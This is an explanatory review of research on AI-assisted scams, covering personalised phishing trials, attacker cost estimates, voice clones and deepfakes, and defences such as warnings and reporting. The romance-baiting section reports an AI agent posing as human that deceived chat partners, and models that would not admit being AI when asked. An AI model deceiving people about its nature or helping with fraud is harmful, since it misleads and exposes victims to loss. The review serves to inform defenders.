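Most scam training teaches people to recognise messages written by humans, but scammers can now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write them. *Digital Deception* (Schmitt and Flechais, 2023) lists three abilities that make this a threat: the models write realistic text, tailor it to each recipient and do both automatically. The mistakes that once gave scams away disappear, a stranger can easily mention the recipient's real work, and each person can get a different email.

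The best evidence on these changes comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which ran a phishing exercise with 7,741 employees of a German university. The results suggest that better writing alone adds little, and that personalisation makes people more likely to click, though the effect is smaller than reported in the headlines.

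### Mistakes that no longer give scams away

Spelling mistakes and clumsy grammar used to help readers recognize scams. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of scams contain an obvious mistake, compared with 2% of genuine messages. A mistake then multiplies the odds that a message is a scam by 20, and clean text lowers them by about 39%. If scammers start using language models and only 5% of scams still contain mistakes, clean text lowers the odds by just 3%, so it gives readers almost no reason to trust a message.

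AI probably helps scammers most if they wrote badly without it, for example because they were working in a foreign language. Language models have shown no clear advantage over competent human writers. At the German university, a generic email written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, drew clicks from 3.7% of the people it reached, compared with 4.1% for one written by a person. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (Bethany et al., 2024) tested emails that seemed to come from inside a university on about 9,000 of its employees, and the AI-written ones worked about as well as the human-written ones.

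*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 37,000 people at three organisations. According to Czybik and colleagues, some of the AI-written emails in that study drew clicks from more than 30% of recipients, particularly at smaller companies, and some did better than traditional phishing. Neither Bethany's team nor Weinz's tailored its emails to individual recipients.

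AI-written scam messages lack the usual mistakes, and people can't reliably tell that AI wrote them. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people which scam texts a language model had written. They were right 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

Trying to spot AI can also cause false alarms. Malloy, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Training of Human and GPT-4 Social Engineering Attack Recognition*, found that participants who thought AI had written more of the emails also called more of them phishing. That habit will cause more mistakes as more honest people use AI to write their emails.

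### A trial of tailored emails

A week before the German exercise began, everyone received a briefing with links to training material and notice that phishing emails would come in the following weeks, but no exact dates. Czybik and colleagues then searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 employees. For 3,310 of these, language models summarised the information and wrote a personalised email, usually a conference invitation, a seminar announcement or a request to collaborate. For another 100, a senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same by hand, with five minutes per person for research and two for writing.

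Everyone else got one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, which asked recipients to reset their password for the university's file-sharing service, and GPT-4o wrote the other, which invited them to a survey about communication at the university.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate (of delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
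| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives the first rate as 10.0% because it divides clicks by the number of emails sent. For the generic emails, it divides by the number delivered, so 10.4% is the fairer comparison.

These people knew that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often if they hadn't been warned, so a real attacker might do better. But a real attacker would also have to get past the spam filter, which the university had set to let these emails through.

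The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI. Only 99 people received the human-written emails, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, and it reflects one person's skill. Czybik and colleagues treat this rate as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is no reason why better models couldn't outperform a researcher who spent seven minutes.

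The models that wrote the personal emails were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and anyone can download them. Far stronger models now exist. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles than the small models did, but they did not measure whether it would also draw more clicks.

### How much personalisation adds

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from their institute, BIFOLD, says "three times" in the headline and 2.4 times in the text. The paper's figure is 2.74, which seems to come from comparing all the personalised emails, including the 99 written by hand, with all the generic ones.

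A more serious problem is that the personalised and generic emails mostly went to different groups of employees. Only employees with public information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The two groups may have different jobs or read their email more or less often. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table divides employees by the length of the profile that the models wrote about them and combines the results for the two generic emails.

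| Public information | Clicked on AI-personalised email | Clicked on generic email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| A lot | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| None | Not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | |

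Among similar people, the personalised emails drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.5. They drew 1.5 times as many as the generic AI-written email alone, a difference that chance could explain.

Even the 1.8 may not be entirely due to personalisation, because the emails also used different stories, and the San Diego trial showed how much the story alone can matter. The generic password email closely resembled ones the university had used in earlier exercises, so some staff may have recognised it. No staff received a generic conference invitation, which would have shown how much of the increase came from the personal details.

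Personalisation hardly worked on the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material about someone, they paraphrased more and drifted further from the facts, so the emails became vaguer. These people clicked on generic emails about as often as their colleagues did, which suggests that they weren't just more careful, although that comparison rests on only ten clicks. Well-known academics may also get so many invitations that they ignore most of them. A better model could make the emails less vague, but it couldn't reduce the number of invitations these academics get.

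### Smaller experiments and bigger numbers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. A reworded spam email drew clicks from 12% of its recipients, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

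The groups had only about 25 people each. Fourteen of the 26 people sent fully automated emails clicked, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. That range is too wide to show that AI now matches human experts. A formatting error also affected 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, which means only about 38% of those who received the correct version did.

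The experts sent everyone the same invitation to apply for work as a research assistant. It did about as well overall as AI emails that mentioned people's own research. A story that suits the audience may therefore matter as much as personal details, though this comparison involved only 24 people at universities.

The volunteers differed from the German staff in ways that could explain the higher rates. They had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. Nobody had warned them about phishing. The researchers also used a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), reports that only 60 of the 101 volunteers either clicked or claimed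 their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have seen the email, so the rate among people who read it could be higher.

*SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing*, a review of 56 studies by Chen, Wu and colleagues, cites an industry report of click rates of up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing operations, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. These numbers match the experiment's so closely that they probably come from the same 101 volunteers, not from real attacks.

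Industry figures on how much phishing AI now writes are no more reliable. Chen and colleagues cite a report that 82.6% of phishing emails show signs of AI use. Hoxhunt, which sells training against these attacks, put the AI-generated share below 5% for most of 2025 and reported a 14-fold increase late in the year, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026). The two figures may measure different things, since a scammer can use AI to write a whole email or just to correct one.

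Another widely reported result is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the experiment was fooled. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (September 2026) reported that AI-written messages "fooled people 28% of the time", compared with 21% for human-written ones. In the experiment, by Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University, the 25 participants knew that the researchers had made the scam texts for them. They ranked 12 printed messages by how convincing they were and said which ones they would have clicked on.

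They chose about 42 of the 150 messages by GPT-4, a 2023 model, and 32 of the 150 by cybersecurity students. A difference of ten messages could easily be due to chance (p = 0.182). The newspaper also says that AI did as well as humans or better "around 80% of the time". It seems to have misread the researchers' estimate of an 80% chance that the AI messages are better on average.

A more recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026), also measured opinions instead of clicks. It used posts from 200 public Instagram accounts to generate about 18,000 emails, and found that ten posts per person were enough. People rated these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. But the researchers sent none of the generated emails, and someone who rates an email highly may still not click on it. The real phishing emails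 were also much less personal, so the study shows that tailored emails seem less suspicious than ordinary phishing, but not that AI tailors them better than a person would.

### When everyone gets a different message

AI also makes it practical for an attacker to send every employee a different email, which could weaken several informal defences. When a whole office gets the same fake parcel notice, one person can warn the others, and the security team can search for copies. A public warning can describe the scam that is going around. These defences work less well if one colleague gets a conference invitation, another a question about a grant and a third a message about a seminar.

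The attacker can also learn from the results. The software that Heiding and colleagues built records who clicks so that its users can adjust the next round of emails. Scammers have always been able to do this, but a person who had to write each version would try far fewer.

There is little direct evidence of how much this matters. Czybik and colleagues sent thousands of different emails, but they did not measure whether the variety stopped coworkers from warning each other. The emails also came from a small set of invented senders, and the researchers note that the university could have blocked those senders by name once it noticed the pattern. To avoid this, an attacker has to keep changing names and web addresses as well as wording, which costs a little more.

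### The clues that remain

Some people argue that AI-written messages change the odds less than they seem to, because even a well-written scam message needs a story, a request and usually a link, and any of these can reveal the scam.

The experiments partly support this view. Heiding's volunteers most often gave the sender as their reason for being suspicious, and 17 of the 25 people at Brigham Young also mentioned it. Seven of those 25 noticed wrong details, such as a colleague who did not exist. Personalised emails may contain more of these errors. The emails in the Instagram study mentioned between 17 and 50 names of people, places and other things, but only one or two came from the target's own posts. The models had invented most of the rest, so a reader who checks a few details has a good chance of finding a false one.

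But people clicked on emails that contained these clues. Academics get plenty of real conference invitations from strangers with links to outside websites, so a fake one can look normal. Pressure is becoming a less useful sign too. At the German university, the few people who completed a survey after clicking on a personalised AI email said they had felt little pressure to click. An attacker who has broken into a colleague's mailbox can also remove the best clue, the wrong sender, by writing from the colleague's own address.

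The argument works better for unusual requests, such as a payment to a new account, which deserve a phone call however well the message is written. Lessons about ordinary links should stop presenting good grammar as reassuring, and should tell people that a stranger who knows about their work may have found the details through a web search that cost a few cents.

### Whether training helps against these emails

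None of these trials compared trained and untrained people's responses to personalised AI emails. Czybik and colleagues could not, because the university and its staff council required a briefing for everyone. They suggest that earlier training had made staff better at spotting generic phishing, since click rates were 5.3% and 7.0% in exercises in 2024 and about 4% in their trial. But those exercises used different emails, and each went to only part of the staff, so the lower rate is weak evidence that training helped.

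The closest test is an online experiment by Malloy and colleagues. The 207 people in the analysis judged ten emails, practised on 40 more with feedback, then judged another ten. Some saw emails written by humans and others saw emails written by GPT-4. In both cases, the text was either plain or formatted by GPT-4 to look like a company's email. Human-written emails formatted by GPT-4 were the hardest to judge, and emails that GPT-4 had both written and formatted were the easiest. A course whose examples all come from a language model may therefore be too easy.

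The experiment can't show how well the practice worked, though, because there was no untrained group and the researchers excluded 18 people whose scores had improved far less than average. The emails also weren't personalised, and people knew they were looking for phishing.

Hoxhunt's data look more encouraging. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that more than 14% of the company's less trained users failed its simulated phishing tests, compared with 2% to 4% of experienced users. Training helped against both human and AI-written emails. But the company did not assign people to training at random, and the AI emails were simple ones from an early version of ChatGPT that fooled people less often than the human-written emails did.

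If 10% of untrained people click on personalised AI emails, a trial comparing trained and untrained people would need only about 430 in each group to detect a halving of that rate with reasonable confidence. Detecting a fall of 1.7 percentage points, the average effect in San Diego, would take about 4,500 in each group. The trial should also include genuine invitations from strangers, to count false alarms.

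### What a click costs the attacker

Suppose training did halve the click rate. Whether that would discourage attackers depends on what each click costs them and what it earns them. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 producing 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. At a click rate of 10%, each click costs $0.30.

| Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|
| 10% | $0.30 |
| 8.3% (a fall like San Diego's) | $0.36 |
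| 5% | $0.60 |
| 1% | $3.00 |

Training that halved the click rate would therefore cost the attacker another 30 cents per click. The attacker could also send each person a second email. If the two attempts were independent, 9.75% of people would click on at least one, almost as many as before the training.

Writing by hand costs much more. Seven minutes of work at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour costs about $4 per email, or $17 per click at the human writer's click rate of 24.2%. At a world average wage of $2.25 an hour, which Heiding and colleagues use for attackers in poorer countries, each click costs about $1.10. The AI's emails are less persuasive but still cost less per click.

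The value of a click is harder to estimate. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack earns $136, based on an industry estimate. They take the share of clicks that earn money from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35%. A click would then be worth about $3.20, and personalised emails would stay profitable until the click rate fell below about 0.9%. At the lowest marketing figure, 0.6%, a click would be worth $0.82 and the break-even click rate would be about 3.7%. These figures are guesses, because nobody has good data on how often a click on a phishing email leads to a loss.

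The three cents also exclude the cost of building the software, and here training could make more difference. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building it would take 260 hours of a specialist's time, worth about $16,000. With their click rate of 54% and the middle assumptions, an attacker would recover that cost after emailing about 9,900 people. At 10% it would take about 69,000 people, and at 5% about 223,000. Good training everywhere might therefore deter a small group that has to build the software from scratch. It would do little to stop someone who already has the software or can get it cheaply from others, and Czybik and colleagues found theirs straightforward to build.

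Even if training greatly reduces clicks, it adds little to the costs of an attacker who already has working software. To change that, training would have to get the click rate below about 0.9%, and no email in the San Diego trial had a rate that low. An organisation can also use phishing-resistant logins, so that an attacker who wants passwords gains almost nothing from a click, even if one in ten people still clicks.

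## Cloned voices, fake video and long conversations

Someone who receives a suspicious email can take time to look up the sender and show it to a colleague. A scammer on the phone expects an answer straight away and can respond to each doubt as it comes up. When a scammer befriends someone over several weeks, the victim has plenty of time to think, but almost every message looks harmless. Most scam training is about single messages with a suspicious link or request, so it doesn't fit phone calls or long conversations well.

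AI makes both kinds of scam easier. Voice cloning software can copy a person's voice from a short recording and make it say anything. Similar software produces fake images and video, and people call all of these deepfakes. Chatbots can keep up a friendly conversation for days.

### A video call that settled a doubt

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK, about a secret transaction. The employee had a "moment of doubt" because the message looked like phishing, according to Global News. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the CFO and other colleagues. He made 15 transfers, which Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million in total.

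Police told the South China Morning Post that everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that the scammers had made the fakes from video and audio they found on YouTube. They also contacted staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to seem more credible. According to The Standard, the fake CFO spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The newspaper describes his speech as a video the scammers had generated, so the fake CFO may not have been able to answer an unexpected question. Dezeen reports that the employee discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with head office.

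He had noticed that a message looked wrong, as phishing training teaches people to do. His mistake was to let the scammers supply the evidence that settled his doubt. The email, the chat messages and the video call seemed to confirm each other, but they all came from the same people. If, before making the first transfer, he had called head office on a number he already had, he would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the video was.

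A similar case followed in Singapore in March 2025. A scammer posing as a CFO contacted the finance director of a multinational company on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer then called to stress that the project was confidential, which gave the director a reason not to ask colleagues. The Singapore Police Force (2025) reports working with Hong Kong police to trace and withhold more than $499,000 of the money four days after the first contact.

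Scammers also imitate relatives. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) cites a news report about a woman who lost $15,000 after scammers cloned her daughter's voice.

### How well people recognise fakes

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether people mistake a clone for the real person. The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners typically said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They typically gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of different people with similar voices, so they weren't simply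 answering "same" every time.

These listeners had never met the speakers, so the result doesn't show whether parents would recognise a clone of their own child. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Barnekow and colleagues in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as fake in 37% of cases. Participants could also answer "no idea", so 37% doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than guessing.

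Another 300 listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues heard one clip at a time and knew that some were fake. The table compares their results with those of *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which analysed 35,532 judgements by players of an online listening game. It also includes two studies of video, *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) and *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. Discrimination (d′) and the response criterion (c) were calculated from the published rates.

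| Study and material | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, voices | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Müller and Choong, voices, 2021 version of the game | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Müller and Choong, voices, 2026 version | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, video | 72% | 79% | 1.39 | 0.11 |
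| *Human detection of political speech deepfakes*, video with a voice actor | 83% | 86% | 2.03 | 0.06 |
| *Human detection of political speech deepfakes*, video with a synthetic voice | 72% | 86% | 1.66 | 0.25 |

People did better than guessing in all of these studies, but still missed between a sixth and two fifths of the fakes. They did best with political speeches, where they could also judge whether a famous person would say such a thing. In the 2026 version of the listening game, the hardest voices to detect came from commercial services, which anyone can use. Players recognised only 61.3% of those as fake.

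Listeners in the 2026 game were worse at telling real speech from fake than listeners in 2021, and slightly more suspicious. Müller and Choong conclude that people have only become more sceptical of real speech, not worse at hearing fakes. But greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. Part of the decline may come from the material, because the 2026 game included real recordings from collections published after 2021.

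Reviews that combine many studies give lower figures. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not significantly better than chance. For audio the average was 62%, with a wide margin of error. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy of 56.1% across 36 studies of still images of faces. These averages cover fakes of very different quality, so they can't predict how well someone will spot a particular fake.

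### The study in which listeners did worse than chance

*Can You Tell It's AI?* tested 22 people in the US on the openings of 16 scam calls, eight spoken by AI and eight by humans. It reports that they classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly and concludes that they did "reliably worse than random guessing". It also reports a d′ of about zero, which would mean that they were guessing. But with two possible answers and no bias towards either, an accuracy of 37.5% would give a d′ of about −0.64. A negative d′ would mean that the listeners heard a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

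The headline figure is low because listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. The published results for each clip imply that between 38 and 73 of the 352 answers were "unsure". Without those, listeners were right between 42% and 47% of the time. The d′ of roughly zero therefore describes their ability better than the headline figure.

Even the corrected figure may not apply to other voices. The experiment used only two AI voices and two human ones, all male, so one human speaker who sounded flat could have lowered the score. The AI voices were also stock voices from a commercial service, so the experiment didn't test whether people can recognise a clone of someone they know.

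Many listeners said they took "um", pauses and breathing as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. About 41% of the listeners had taken some cybersecurity training, and they got 40% of the clips right, hardly better than the whole group.

A similar problem affects the finding by Erscoi and Kinnunen that 47 listeners detected fully synthetic speech at "below-chance levels". Listeners marked the parts of each recording that sounded fake, and the researchers counted every unmarked fifth of a second in a synthetic recording as a miss. Someone who correctly marked one suspicious word and left the rest blank would have scored close to zero.

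Except in the voice-matching test by Barrington and colleagues, researchers told participants that they might encounter fakes, which real scammers don't do. Barrington and colleagues expect people to do worse when they are paying less attention. Gohsen and colleagues tested this with 30 people and found that a light memory task generally made no difference. But their task, remembering earlier items in a sequence, is much less stressful than hearing what sounds like a daughter begging for help.

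### Training people to detect deepfakes

Training can improve detection, at least for a short time. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons on AI-generated images or to no lesson. The most effective lesson described five common kinds of error, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, with a picture of each. People who saw it recognised 74.3% of the fakes straight afterwards, while people given no lesson recognised 61.3%. Those who read the same descriptions without pictures recognised 68.8%. Practice with feedback but no explanation didn't help.

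Two weeks later, the group that had seen the illustrated lesson recognised 68.4% of fakes, compared with 63.5% for the group without a lesson. The difference could be due to chance, but only 764 people returned, so the study could have missed a small effect.

Geissler and colleagues say that their lessons maintained trust in real images, but the evidence for that is weak. People who saw the illustrated lesson recognised 80.0% of the real images, while people who had no lesson recognised 84.0%, and the margin of error allows for a drop of up to nine points. People seem to have become better at telling real images from fake ones, but also more suspicious. Calculated from the average rates, d′ (the ability to tell the images apart) rose from 1.28 to 1.49, while c (the tendency to call images real) fell from 0.35 to 0.09.

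*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain, from a different approach. The training directed people's attention to general qualities of a face, such as symmetry, attractiveness and how memorable it is. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their average accuracy nearly doubled. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, but untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. The training may have worked so well because it corrected this consistent mistake.

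That also limits the training, since a generator that makes less regular faces would remove the clue. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the researchers have so far tested only faces from StyleGAN, one family of image generators. They repeated the result with new participants in Canada but are still working on making the benefit last.

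The evidence for voices is less encouraging. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the gains from teaching people what to listen for as modest. In one study, a short lesson on features such as pitch, pauses and breathing helped undergraduates judge clips they had been unsure about. In another, hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly. Players of the listening game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, even though they learned the correct answer every time. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up sooner. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of deepfakes in general and found that attempts to improve detection had mixed results.

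Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. But they tested recordings, and in a real call a longer conversation also gives the scammer more time to persuade.

### A synthetic voice is not the same as a scam

People who could detect every synthetic voice would still be exposed to scams. All 16 clips in *Can You Tell It's AI?* were scams, including the eight that humans had recorded, so a listener who classified every voice correctly and trusted the human ones would have trusted eight scams.

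Many honest organisations also use synthetic voices. Sun and colleagues mention their use in customer service, virtual assistants and tools for people with disabilities. One listener in *Can You Tell It's AI?* decided a fake bank call was "definitely AI generated by that particular bank for customer services".

Suppose that 1% of calls about people's bank accounts are scams, that half of the scam calls use a synthetic voice, and that a fifth of the genuine ones do too. Out of 1,000 calls, 5 scams and 198 genuine calls would have a synthetic voice. Someone who recognised every synthetic voice and hung up on it would still get five scam calls from humans, and only 2.5% of the calls they rejected would be scams.

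A synthetic voice is much stronger evidence of a scam when the caller claims to be a particular person. A bank has ordinary reasons to use one, but a daughter who says she has just been in a car accident usually does not. People often miss good clones, though, so a voice that sounds real is a poor reason to trust the call.

The request is usually easier to assess than the voice. Sharing a security code, making a secret payment or transferring money to a new account could cause a loss whether the caller's voice is human or not, so the listener can decide to check through another channel without first working out who or what is speaking.

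### Friendship as preparation for fraud

Checking the request works less well when the scammer spends weeks without asking for anything. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance online and later steers the victim towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, mostly in large compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

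According to the interviews, the scam is carried out in stages. Workers send large numbers of casual messages, such as a text to a "wrong number", to find people who have money and seem lonely. They then chat with the most promising people every day, using scripts and an invented life story. Once the victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who introduces the investment. At first, the fake trading site often lets the victim withdraw some real money, so a cautious victim who tests it with a small sum may become more confident in it.

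Each of the earlier messages would pass an ordinary check. A scammer is about as likely as a real friend to ask how someone's day went, so even hundreds of such questions are little evidence that the sender is honest. But the person receiving them comes to trust the sender more as they add up. By the time money comes up, the victim is judging advice from someone they think they know well.

Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the labour goes into finding victims and building trust, mostly through scripted text that a language model could write. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other operations may differ. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, everyone reported using ChatGPT daily to translate, polish or draft messages. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. The researchers heard of no operation that had fully automated the friendship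 stage, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models.

### An AI agent that people trusted more

To test whether AI could do this work, Gressel and colleagues asked volunteers to spend at least 15 minutes a day for a week chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers designed it to delay its replies, make small typing errors and restart the conversation after a long silence. The human partners had six hours of training and followed a similar plan, which the researchers based on real scammers' instructions.

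The AI agent scored higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007), and participants sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human partners.

With 22 participants, these percentages correspond to about ten and four people. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no statistical test for it. Everyone received both requests, so the p-value could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.18, depending on how many people agreed to both, which the paper doesn't report. The AI agent also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, each with a different explanation, so some people may have preferred one app.

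The study has other limits. Participants came mostly from a university community, and 10 of the 32 who enrolled withdrew before the end. The researchers say the withdrawals were unrelated to the study, but people who stay for a week of daily chats may be unusually sociable. Participants had also agreed to talk, whereas many people would ignore a stranger's text. Installing a harmless app is a much smaller step than investing savings, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would lose money.

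The comparison may also have favored the AI. Real scammers have months of practice, and their managers may punish them for missing targets, while the human partners were university employees doing the task as part of their ordinary jobs. But far stronger models have since replaced the two the researchers used. The experiment is good evidence that an AI agent can sustain a convincing friendship for a week, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer.

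Asking the partner directly offers little protection. Some participants had doubts, but the agent's explanations satisfied nearly all of them. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the reply that he was typing between work projects. In a separate test, the researchers told three leading models to keep up a human identity and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" None of their replies disclosed that they were AI. Gressel and colleagues suggest setting tasks that models do poorly, such as certain counting problems, but these tests could stop working as models improve, and a human scammer would pass them.

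Software that checks messages one at a time has the same difficulty as the victim. Gressel and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, covering the stages before any request for money, and ran them through three content filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2% of them, compared with 97.6% of a set of tax scams that used threats and urgency. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. None of the filters was designed specifically to detect romance-baiting, so the test doesn't show that a purpose-built system would fail.

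Gressel and colleagues propose that filters check how a whole conversation develops, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and then leads to talk of money. People can apply a simpler version themselves by refusing any investment recommended by someone they have met only online, however long they have been talking. It is easier to decide on this rule before the friendship starts, because following it months later may mean accepting that a close friend never existed.

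## Warnings, filters and staff reports

A rule agreed in advance helps only if people remember it when a scam arrives. A warning on the message itself can remind them, but it appears only if software has noticed something odd. Staff reports and filters require even less effort from most people. When one employee reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from everyone else's inbox. A good filter can stop the email before anyone reads it.

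### Warnings on suspicious emails

Many emails are hard for filters to classify as genuine or fraudulent. Blocking every doubtful one would lose genuine mail, so organisations let most of them through, sometimes with a warning banner at the top.

The 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues also tested these banners. The company randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning on the simulated phishing emails. The short warning told them to be careful because the email looked suspicious. The detailed one added reasons, such as a link that led somewhere other than the address it displayed. Each group received about 39,300 emails, and the rates in the table are shares of emails sent.

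| Warning | Clicks | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 (10.1%) | 2,994 (7.6%) |
| Short | 1,427 (3.6%) | 998 (2.5%) |
| Detailed | 1,289 (3.3%) | 893 (2.3%) |

Both warnings cut clicks by about two thirds, while training in San Diego cut them by about an eighth on average. The trials used different emails and workplaces, but the gap is very large.

The extra reasons made little difference. Employees who saw the detailed warning clicked 138 fewer times than those who saw the short one, which was not statistically significant. Lain and colleagues point out that they copied the usual style of email warnings rather than trying a radical redesign. Another likely explanation is that people react to the banner without reading the list, just as most employees closed their training pages unread. The trial did not record what anyone read.

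Warnings may not work this well in normal use. The company put these banners only on its simulated phishing emails, so employees could have learned that a banner always meant phishing, or a test. A real filter makes mistakes. Suppose that 1 email in 1,000 is a scam, and that the filter puts a banner on 90% of scams and 1% of genuine emails. About 11 of every 12 banners would then be on genuine emails, and people would have good reason to ignore them.

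Lain and colleagues cite research showing that warnings lose some of their effect when people see them too often, which psychologists call habituation. Their own trial could hardly detect this, because each employee saw at most eight of the banners in 15 months. The banners looked like the standard Outlook warnings employees already knew, so a familiar design was not enough to make people ignore them. Habituation is also a problem for banks when they warn customers before a payment.

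An employer could measure habituation by adding the banner to a random half of the incoming emails its filter is unsure about. After a year, it could compare the two halves to see how people handled scams and genuine emails. It should also check how people treat emails without a banner, since they may assume those emails are safe.

### From one report to everyone's inbox

A warning protects only the person who sees it, but a report can protect colleagues who would have noticed nothing. The company in the 15-month trial gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button in Outlook, including 6,300 who were not otherwise part of the trial. Rozema and Davis describe a similar system at their financial technology company. Put together, the steps are:

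1. An employee presses the button. At the first company, they could also tick a box to say that they had opened the link or attachment.
2. A second automatic filter examines the email. It can take longer than the first and follow the links. It can also be stricter, because a mistake no longer delays everyone's mail.
3. Security staff look at the doubtful cases and confirm or overturn the filter's verdict.
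4. The team searches for similar emails, removes them from other inboxes and blocks the sender.
5. The team secures the accounts of anyone who has already fallen for the email, and the reporter learns whether it was malicious.

About 10% of the reports of simulated emails came within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If people click at the same pace, removing an email after half an hour would prevent 60% to 70% of clicks.

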